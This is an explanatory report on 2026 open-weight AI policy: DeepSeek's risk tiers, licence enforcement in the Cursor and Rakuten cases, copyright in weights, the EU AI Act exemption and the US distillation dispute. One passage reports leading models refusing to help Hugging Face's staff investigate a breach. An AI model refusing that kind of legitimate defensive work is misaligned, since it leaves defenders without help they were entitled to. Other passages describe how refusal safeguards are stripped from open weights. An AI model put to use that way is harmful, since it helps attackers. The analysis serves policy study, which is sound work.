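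Now suppose that Larch succeeds in 4 of the 50 attempts. DeepSeek cannot show a margin, so it may postpone releasing the weights, publish another version or limit the model's hacking skills. It can keep selling the full model online in the meantime.

Six months later, another company publishes a model that scores 83 on the hacking test. Larch's score of 81 is now below that of the strongest downloadable model, so Larch's hacking rating falls to L1, which requires no safety margin. Larch can still break into the network in 4 of 50 attempts.

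This follows from rating models by comparison. The argument is that attackers can already download a better model, so Larch adds little danger. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. The objection is that one careless developer can lower the standard for all the others. A second dangerous model may also add risk by running on cheaper hardware or working better for particular attacks.

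### What DeepSeek decides for itself

The tier can depend on which test DeepSeek chooses. If Z.ai had followed the policy, GLM-5.3 would have been L3 on CyberGym, where it beat the closed models, but L2 on ExploitBench, where it was far behind them. In Z.ai's comparison, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for the best closed model, a difference of seven or eight tasks out of 1,507 that a second run could reverse.

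DeepSeek also decides where its red lines are. According to the policy text quoted by Actualno, they rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. ChinaTechNews reports that there are no fixed numerical limits and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin for its most capable models. In the Larch example, DeepSeek would have to decide whether one success in 50 attempts still left a sufficient margin, and it might never publish that figure.

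Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the ethics committee will have at least seven members and may include outside experts. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year. A committee with several independent members could be an effective check on the company, but one made up of employees would be weaker, even with evaluators separated from release managers. The policy also does not give users a right to the weights of a model that passes, as a change date in a licence would.

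The tests may also underestimate what people can do with the weights. ChinaTechNews and TechNode describe tests that remove the online filters, but neither mentions further training of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Such training could matter a lot. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai more than doubled the previous model's ExploitBench score by training the same base model further. Few attackers could afford as much training as Z.ai, but tests that include no further training would miss smaller gains too.

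DeepSeek would benefit from a strict rating, because withholding the weights would make it the only seller of its best model. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model so far. Inc. Russia expects that if it did, companies that must keep data on their own machines would turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. That competition gives DeepSeek a reason not to use the L3 rule merely to protect sales.

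### Public versions with weaker hacking skills

A developer can limit a model's abilities and release it instead of withholding it entirely. Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking skills before DeepSeek announced its policy, according to Actualno. MiniMax also weakened the public version of M4, whose weights it has yet to publish.

How well this works for open weights depends on the method. Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves its knowledge in place. Transformer calls such safeguards trivial to remove from an open-weight model, and OpenAI removed them from gpt-oss in its own test.

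A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max and OpenAI did with some chemical and biological material for gpt-oss. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training, and the filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool.

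Hacking skills are harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because a model that can find the cause of a crash can often find a security flaw by the same reasoning. Z.ai's experience suggests that skill at debugging and skill at finding security flaws grow together. Removing too much may make a model worse at programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

Weakening a model's abilities also hurts defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems that involved OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. An attacker with time and skill may be able to restore some of a weakened model's abilities, but a small company's security staff are more likely to use the version they are given.

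### Can licence terms prevent misuse?

Licence terms add very little to the criminal law for someone who runs a model on their own machine. A person who uses GLM-5.3 to break into a bank already risks prison, so the threat of a lawsuit from Z.ai for breach of licence is hardly an extra deterrent. Z.ai would also have to learn that its model was involved, and the bank usually cannot tell which model, if any, wrote the attack.

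Licence terms can do more when they apply to hosts, because hosts are easier to find and they process every request. A licence could require each host, whatever its revenue, to check who its customers are, keep records and close accounts that it finds being used for attacks. Independent hosts would then have some of the control that OpenAI and Anthropic have over their own services. None of the licences on Llama, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max or GLM-5.3 includes these requirements.

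Under such a clause, small hosts would have to pay for the checks and customers would lose some privacy. Hosts abroad could ignore the rule until the developer sued them. A developer might also have trouble proving a violation, because only the host has the records.

The clause would work best for very large models, because most people can use them only through a host. It would have almost no effect on a model like the smaller gpt-oss, which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. For small models, a developer's only effective precautions are those it takes before publishing the weights.

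## Whether licence terms are obeyed: Cursor, Rakuten and an audit

Z.ai can review only hosts that contact it, and Moonshot's rule depends on companies displaying the required name. In March 2026 two large companies launched models without naming the Chinese developers whose weights they had built on. Outsiders exposed both omissions within hours, but neither developer appears to have sued.

### Cursor's Composer 2

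Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models write and change software. On 19 March it launched its own model, Composer 2, at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that the company advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" but did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

A developer who posts as Fynn found out by sending Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what passes between an application and the internet. One request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". According to vc.ru's *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2*, Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous Composer but not yet for the new one. A Moonshot researcher, Yulun Du, then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to K2.5's. In a post that later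 disappeared, Du wrote that Cursor had neither respected the licence nor paid Moonshot.

Moonshot's display rule applied to Cursor, whose revenue had passed 2 billion dollars a year. That is about 167 million a month, more than eight times the rule's threshold of 20 million. vc.ru wrongly describes the rule as a ban on commercial use by large services. The published licence required credit but not payment, so it gave no basis for Du's complaint about payment.

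Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the "open-source base" and said it accounted for about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reported that co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss" and promised to name the base next time. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks, the hosting company.

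Whether Cursor broke the licence depends on that arrangement, whose terms the companies have not published. Moonshot can waive the rule, and its later K3 licence exempted customers of its certified partners. Without a waiver, Cursor was in breach from launch day. Naming Kimi in a blog post would not have fixed this, because the licence requires the name in the product's interface.

Cursor did become more open about its base model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes how the company trained it further, mostly on code, before the reinforcement learning. In May Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same weights, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). SpaceX bought the company in August. By November Cursor was telling Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Faisal (2026),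 in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, gives the reason as geopolitical risk, not the licence.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten announced its model on 17 March as Japan's largest, with about 700 billion parameters, and claimed support from the economy ministry. It published the weights with a configuration file, which software needs to load the model. According to Black & White Path's *Japan's 'Self‑Developed' 700B AI Model*, developers opened this file within hours of the announcement. It listed the model type as "deepseek_v3", and its other settings, including 61 layers, also matched DeepSeek's.

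DeepSeek allows anyone to do what Rakuten did, as long as they keep its copyright line and the MIT licence text. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reported that Rakuten had deleted DeepSeek's MIT licence file and added a file called NOTICE, and that critics accused the company of "license laundering".

The accusation is right only if DeepSeek's notice was missing altogether. Rakuten may put its own additions under Apache 2.0, as it did, and the MIT licence does not specify a name for the file containing the notice. If the NOTICE file reproduces DeepSeek's copyright line and the MIT text, Rakuten has met the licence's condition.

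The critics also assume that Rakuten started from the MIT-licensed V3 of March 2025 rather than the December 2024 original, whose licence required distributors to pass on its list of forbidden uses. Rakuten's configuration file identifies the design but not the version. If Rakuten used the December weights, adding DeepSeek's notice would not be enough, since Apache 2.0 has no such list.

Neither company seems to have answered the complaint in public. In late July Rakuten still described the model on its download page as "leveraging the best from the open-source community", without naming DeepSeek. DeepSeek lost no income, only credit. Japanese officials arguably had more reason to object than DeepSeek did, if they had supported the project believing that Rakuten was training a model from scratch.

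### How often the notices go missing

Omissions like the one Rakuten's critics alleged are common. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people who publish and use AI models include the documents that permissive licences require. From the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, they kept those whose training datasets they could identify and that had at least one "like" or a descendant with one. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that load these models. This gave them 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model.

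In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label (BSD is a similar permissive licence). The researchers scanned the files in those chains for the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder.

| Type | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
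| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the models lacked the text of the licence they advertised. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from fifteen well-known publishers, only 7 had both documents. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the websites' design is partly responsible, since GitHub users usually add a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users name a licence in the model's description.

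The researchers then took the few models that had both documents and looked for each model's copyright notice in the applications that used it. They found it in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%.

This second figure probably overstates how many application developers break a licence. A Python program that loads a model by name usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it, so its author has not distributed a copy. MIT and Apache 2.0 require notices only from people who distribute copies. The search also looked for the exact wording of each notice, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it missed rephrased ones.

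There is better evidence that licence texts are missing, but publishers left them out, so this does not show users disobeying the terms. Jewitt and colleagues warn that a user may have no valid permission without the text. In practice, though, a developer that labelled its model "MIT" would have difficulty suing someone who relied on the label.

The sample is also unusual, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. It excludes custom licences, so it cannot show whether large companies respect Moonshot's or Meta's thresholds. It also leaves out programs with private code, which include most commercial products.

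### Whether copyright covers weights

A developer can attach conditions to a licence because copyright law otherwise forbids copying. An American appeals court applied this to open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), where a company had copied free software for model railways and left out the author's notices. The court held that such conditions are enforceable under copyright, so a person who ignores them can be liable for infringement as well as breach of contract. Jewitt and colleagues also cite a 2024 Paris appeal ruling that ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages to the software firm Entr'Ouvert.

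This reasoning fails if copyright does not protect the weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable work. American law gives this view some support. It requires a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court ruled in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that effort alone does not earn protection. Training is expensive, but a program sets the individual numbers.

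The opposing argument is that people make creative choices when they select the texts, design the training and decide which answers to reward. A photographer owns a picture even though the camera records it, and a developer could claim weights in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a photographer can see and arrange the scene, while a developer cannot foresee the value of any particular weight. European law also protects databases that were expensive to compile, but only if their items can be retrieved individually, which hardly describes weights.

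The best-known rulings on weights concern whether a model contains unlawful copies of its training material. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. In the same month a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights.

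### What remains if only contract applies

If copyright does not cover model weights, a developer has to rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose two companies, each with 50 million dollars in revenue, sell access to Kimi K3 without Moonshot's consent. The first downloaded the weights from Moonshot's page and read the terms, while the second got a copy of the file from an acquaintance. If copyright covers the weights, Moonshot can sue both and ask a court to stop them. If it does not, Moonshot can argue that the first company accepted the terms by using the model after reading them, but the second may never have agreed to anything.

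Moonshot would also have to prove its loss. In a case against a host, it could do this by pointing to the revenue share that other hosts pay. The loss from a missing name in an editor like Cursor's is much harder to measure.

Bans on particular uses have the weakest legal basis, even if copyright does cover weights. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an American appeals court held that breaking a computer game's ban on automated players was a breach of contract but not copyright infringement, because the ban did not concern copying or any other act that copyright reserves to the owner. A ban on military use looks much the same. Jewitt and colleagues also cite the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are fragile.

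Signed agreements avoid most of these difficulties. Amazon, which reportedly pays Moonshot according to customers' use of K3, would owe the money whether or not anyone owns copyright in the weights. But a host's willingness to sign depends partly on the risk it sees in refusing, so the legal doubt may help the large clouds negotiate a lower share.

If nobody owns the weights, permissive licences are affected least, because a user of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would not need the permission that the MIT licence gives. Some uncertainty remains about patents, which the MIT text does not mention.

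### OpenMDW 1.1

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW to remove this uncertainty for users. Version 1.1 covers "Model Materials", meaning the models and any related data, documents and software that the developer provides under the licence. Recipients may use all of them under whatever rights exist, so the permission holds whichever view of copyright is correct. People who distribute the materials must keep the licence text and notices, and the developer makes no claim on the model's output.

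One clause ends the licence of a user who sues for infringement, unless the other side sued first. If a newspaper used one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and then sued Nvidia for training it on the newspaper's articles, the newspaper would lose its licence to the model. Dolan (2026) says in *For Approval*, the Linux Foundation's application to the Open Source Initiative, that extending this rule from patents to copyright was the only substantive change from version 1.0. Dolan replied to critics that the plaintiff could still win damages and would give up only its own right to the model. That loss matters only if some right protects the weights. If Dolan is correct that they are mere data, copyright law probably wouldn't stop the newspaper from using them.

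Richard Fontana of Red Hat told TechTarget that some people may think the copyright trigger goes too far, since many programmers believe that AI companies misused their code for training. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026), another lawyer, objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. Chestek feared that a developer could treat this as a duty, though an impossible one, and end the licence of a user who had not fulfilled it. Dolan answered that the paragraph only says who bears the risk, and that only a lawsuit triggers termination. The Initiative was still reviewing the licence in August, when Open Source For You published *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*.

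*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the project's own blog, reports that twelve groups of publishers had used OpenMDW for 48 models or sets of models by the end of that month. Moonshot has little reason to adopt the licence, since it would let every host sell K3 without paying. OpenMDW also wouldn't solve the problem that Jewitt and colleagues measured, because publishers can leave out its text as easily as the MIT text.

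### Who can be made to comply

Large hosts are the easiest to hold to a licence, because they advertise their models by name and a developer can test their service. A threshold on hosting revenue therefore applies mostly to companies the developer can find, whatever the threshold's legal basis.

Licence breaches are harder to detect when a company uses a model inside its own product than when it publishes the weights. Fynn identified Cursor's model because Cursor sent the model's name in readable form. A more careful company could have hidden the name, although a tokenizer test might still have revealed the model. Rakuten could not easily hide its model's origin because it published the weights. In both cases the only visible penalty was embarrassment, which deters companies with a reputation to protect.

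If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have almost nothing to examine. Breaches may come to light when an employee complains or when a prospective buyer's lawyers ask which models the company runs. TechTarget advises companies to list every open-weight model they use along with its licence, and a company that does this will probably comply without pressure from the developer.

Almost no licence term can be enforced against a private user who has downloaded the weights. Moonshot does not know who runs K2.5 at home or what they do with it, and a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover, so these users comply only if they choose to.

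## The European Union's exemption for open-source models

In the European Union, the wording of a model's licence helps determine the developer's legal duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. It lifts some of these duties for models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer can therefore lose the exemption by including a clause that brings in money from hosts.

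### What falls away and what remains

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the exemption. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and the model can produce language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that many operations, so nearly every well-known open-weight language model counts as general-purpose.

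| Duty | Closed model or restrictive licence | Open-source licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (developers based elsewhere) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
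| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The two copyright-related duties still apply to open-source models because releasing a model under an open licence discloses little about its training data. The exemption saves developers some paperwork and the cost of a representative, which matters more to a start-up than to a large company such as Alibaba.

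The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

Kimi K3 is probably above the Act's computation threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion, and the Act also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning. If K3 is over the threshold, Moonshot would have the full set of duties even under the MIT licence. Because the exemption doesn't remove these duties for models above the threshold,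 licence wording matters most for small and medium-sized models.

A company that adapts someone else's model can also take on some duties. The Commission expects this when the further training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor said that Kimi K2.5, the model it adapted, accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, so Cursor's further training used about three times as much as the original. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor must document its changes and summarise the data it added. It cannot claim the exemption because it has not published Composer 2's weights.

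### Which licence limits end the exemption

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model, and the developer loses the exemption if any of these rights is missing. The developer may require credit, and may require people who redistribute the model to keep the same terms. The European Commission gives four examples of limits that disqualify a licence:

- permission only for non-commercial use or research;
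- a ban on redistributing the model;
- an extra licence for companies above a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

MiniMax's M2.7 licence does not qualify for the exemption because it bans commercial use, the first example on the Commission's list of disqualifying restrictions. The list does not include revenue thresholds, but the Commission's rules on charging cover them.

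It is harder to judge whether a licence that forbids some uses qualifies for the exemption. A licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but the Commission accepts safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate and not unfairly single out certain users. A ban on designing biological weapons would very likely be accepted. Meta's ban on military use is more doubtful, since Meta exempted American agencies and their contractors from it.

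Z.ai's security review for the largest hosts of GLM-5.3 would probably not qualify for the Commission's exception, although the case is borderline because Z.ai could call the review a safety term. The exception concerns dangerous uses, whereas Z.ai's clause depends on the host's size and leaves approval to Z.ai.

The Commission is more lenient here than the Open Source Initiative, which accepts no limits on purpose.

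### Which ways of charging end it

A developer can also lose the exemption by making money from the model in certain ways. The European Commission treats a developer as charging for the model if it requires payment above a certain scale of use, or if people have to buy support before they can use the model. The same applies if the model is available only on the developer's own site and that site charges for access or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure.

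Selling optional services does not disqualify a model from the exemption. DeepSeek can sell API access to V4-Pro because anyone may run the weights without paying. The Commission also allows premium versions with extra features, so Alibaba's more capable paid version of Qwen3.8-Max would not by itself rule out the exemption.

The rule on paid sites affects release timing. Until its weights are published, a model fails the test of public availability and usually the test on charging as well. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 for eleven days before publishing it, so it could not have claimed the exemption during that time under any licence. A developer with a short release gap therefore needs its documentation ready on launch day, which removes much of the exemption's benefit. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights under its December policy while selling access in Europe, it will have to meet the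 full duties for that model.

### The tests applied to four licences

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on these licences. The results below are inferences from the guidelines and do not cover systemic risk.

| Licence | Term that matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | Keep the copyright and licence notices | Passes |
| Llama licences | Separate permission above 700 million monthly users | Fails |
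| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for hosts in groups with more than $20 million in yearly revenue | Fails |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Separate licence for hosts and makers of work assistants in groups with more than $50 million | Fails |

MIT is the easiest case, although DeepSeek must also publish enough information about the model's design and use.

Llama's user limit is almost the same as the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a law firm's commentary, also lists user thresholds among the disqualifying terms. Llama 4 has a further problem because it denies a licence to companies based in the EU, and the Commission does not allow unfair discrimination by country of origin. Under the Act, Meta has until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

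The Commission requires that the developer neither restrict nor charge for use, with no exception for large companies. Moonshot could argue that K3 is free for almost everyone and that its clause restricts only a few large sellers, but the requirement covers those sellers too. Moonshot's reported revenue share is also a payment for use above a certain scale. The K2 licence probably meets the requirement, because it asks only that very large products display the model's name, which is a form of credit.

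Alibaba's clause fails for the same reasons as Moonshot's. It also requires a separate licence for one type of product, which matches the Commission's fourth example. Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose hosting clause resembles Moonshot's, would probably fail too.

### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed rules for high-risk systems. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none to the open-source exemption. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows the exemption and the $10^{25}$ threshold unchanged.

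The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), it can demand access to a model's weights and source code. In urgent cases it can stop a developer from offering a model even before formal proceedings begin, though this would not affect copies already downloaded.

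The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents developers in dealings with the office.

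According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal talks. Open-source developers must also publish this summary, so a company that thought an MIT licence exempted it from the Act could have received a request.

Meta may face more questions than its rivals because it has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's guidelines say that companies outside the code may receive more requests.

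In November, campaigners and researchers were still urging the EU to follow the requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The enforcement steps reported so far have not depended on whether a licence was open source.

### When would a developer open up to qualify?

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, ask how a developer responds when a regulator sets a threshold of openness. In their model, a developer and a specialist firm first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. The developer's profit is

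$$U=\left[\epsilon\omega+\delta(1-\omega)\right]\alpha_1-\alpha_0\omega-c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega)-p$$

where the penalty $p$ applies only if openness $\omega$ is below the legal threshold $\theta$. The other terms are:

- $\omega$ runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything published, with no limits on use).
- $\alpha_0$ is the model's original performance and $\alpha_1$ its performance after the specialist's work. Revenue equals $\alpha_1$.
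- $\delta$ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, and $\epsilon$ is the value of a good reputation from an open one.
- $\alpha_0\omega$ is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, and $c$ the cost of hosting it.

Qiu and colleagues find that the developer is indifferent between closing the model and just meeting the threshold when

$$p=\theta\left(\delta+\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1}-\epsilon-c\right)\alpha_1$$

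If the penalty is lower than that, the developer keeps the model closed. Suppose a model earns 10 million dollars and the specialist adds nothing to it. The developer's share is 0.8, its reputational gain is 0.15 and its hosting cost is 0.05. Keeping the model closed then earns the developer 7.5 million dollars before any penalty.

With a threshold of 0.2, the developer keeps 4.3 million if it complies, so it opens the model only if the penalty exceeds 3.2 million. With a threshold of 0.5, complying would lose it half a million, so it stays closed and pays any penalty up to 7.5 million. Above that, it withdraws the model. This example holds the revenue split fixed, but in the full model regulation also changes the split.

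The results depend on the model's initial quality. A weak model gains a lot from the specialist's work, so a moderate threshold can leave both firms better off. With a stronger model, the threshold can still produce more openness, but the specialist gains at the developer's expense. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer ignores it and both firms end up worse off.

The penalty corresponds only loosely to European law, because the EU does not fine developers for keeping a model closed. It is better understood as the cost of the extra documentation and the representative, which is surely small next to up to 30% of what the large clouds earn from K3. Under the model, Moonshot would therefore probably keep its clause even if K3 were below the systemic-risk threshold. But a developer whose small model earns little from hosting gives up almost nothing by choosing Apache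 2.0.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They include only one developer, so rivals cannot push it to open up, and they leave out the safety risks of releasing a capable model. They reduce openness to a single number, but it is unclear whether Moonshot, which publishes K3's weights but restricts hosting, is more open than a developer that published only its training data. They also assume their cost equations rather than estimating them from companies' accounts.

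### The G7's spectrum

Under the AI Act, a developer either has the open-source exemption or does not. The G7 digital ministers instead adopted four grades of openness on 29 May 2026 and published them in early June. They state that openness "is not binary" and ask anyone who calls a model "open" to specify which parts are available and under what restrictions. The aim is to prevent "open washing", in which a company makes its model sound more open than it is.

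The grades are most useful for separating models that people often group together. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that 40 were not closed. None of these reached the top two grades, which require training code. Half were "Open Weights AI", with an open-source licence, and half were "Weights Available AI", with a restrictive one.

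The Act's exemption roughly follows the line between those two lower grades, since the Commission does not require training code or data. However, the G7 ministers put any model with use restrictions in the lowest grade, while the Commission allows narrow safety terms. A model whose licence bans only work on biological weapons could therefore be "Weights Available" under the G7 grades and still qualify for the exemption.

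The G7 document is non-binding and leaves existing laws as they are, so a developer cannot use its grade to claim the exemption.

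## Washington and Beijing: should governments limit open weights?

The EU uses a model's licence to decide how much paperwork its developer must complete. In the United States, officials spent much of 2026 debating whether American companies should be allowed to use Chinese open-weight models at all. The dispute escalated in July over Kimi K3, and by December it involved most of the large AI companies, Congress and the Chinese government.

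### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, five days before Moonshot published K3's weights, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote on X that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Training a rival model on Fable's answers would have broken Anthropic's terms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil Fable secretly and on a large scale (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses.

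A month earlier, the administration had held off on the same step to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

Anthropic had made similar complaints before, claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*. By September its count of suspicious exchanges had reached nearly 200 million, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

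Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design. The Chinese government also rejected the charge. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese ministry's spokesperson both denied it and defended distillation, arguing that developers in both countries commonly distil models.

The timing makes it unlikely that Fable explains much of K3's ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3 came out, and a government order three days after the launch forced it to switch the model off for a time. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models. Uren notes that Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has itself accused people linked to Moonshot of distillation, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also considers the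 effect of distillation overstated.

But distillation probably did help Chinese developers. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say that American companies' defences against it have slowed Moonshot and are partly to blame for the delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

### The industry letter

The threat of sanctions worried American companies that build on Chinese weights or sell computing power to those who do. On 24 July, 25 organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, the security firm CrowdStrike and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*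 (2026) put the total at 77.

OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness but showed the need for a national framework to test models.

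Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous abilities as "a public good".

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. Such a government would not need to publish the weights, so banning American businesses from using them would not protect against this. Amodei also worries about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but such a ban would be unlikely to stop them. Anthropic therefore supports stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model,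 open or closed. Less capable models, such as those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

### The August exemption

On 4 August the White House showed the industry its plan for testing advanced models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies take part voluntarily and that the government gets 30 days to examine a model before release. The plan covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term. It exempts all open models, American and Chinese, and no part of it may be read as restricting open models after their release.

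Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme could never have covered Moonshot or Alibaba, which have little reason to seek Washington's approval. However, his point does not explain why the plan exempts American open models such as Meta's.

The exemption is also hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to Axios that the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. The plan may still change, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry at the same meeting they were considering adding open-weight models.

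### The arguments for control

A closed developer can keep a dangerous model from the public, but this only delays public access to such capabilities if others publish similar models. In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview. The unnamed developer competes with Z.ai, so its comparison calls for some caution. If the comparison is right, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders about five months before anyone could download a comparable model, which nobody could then withdraw.

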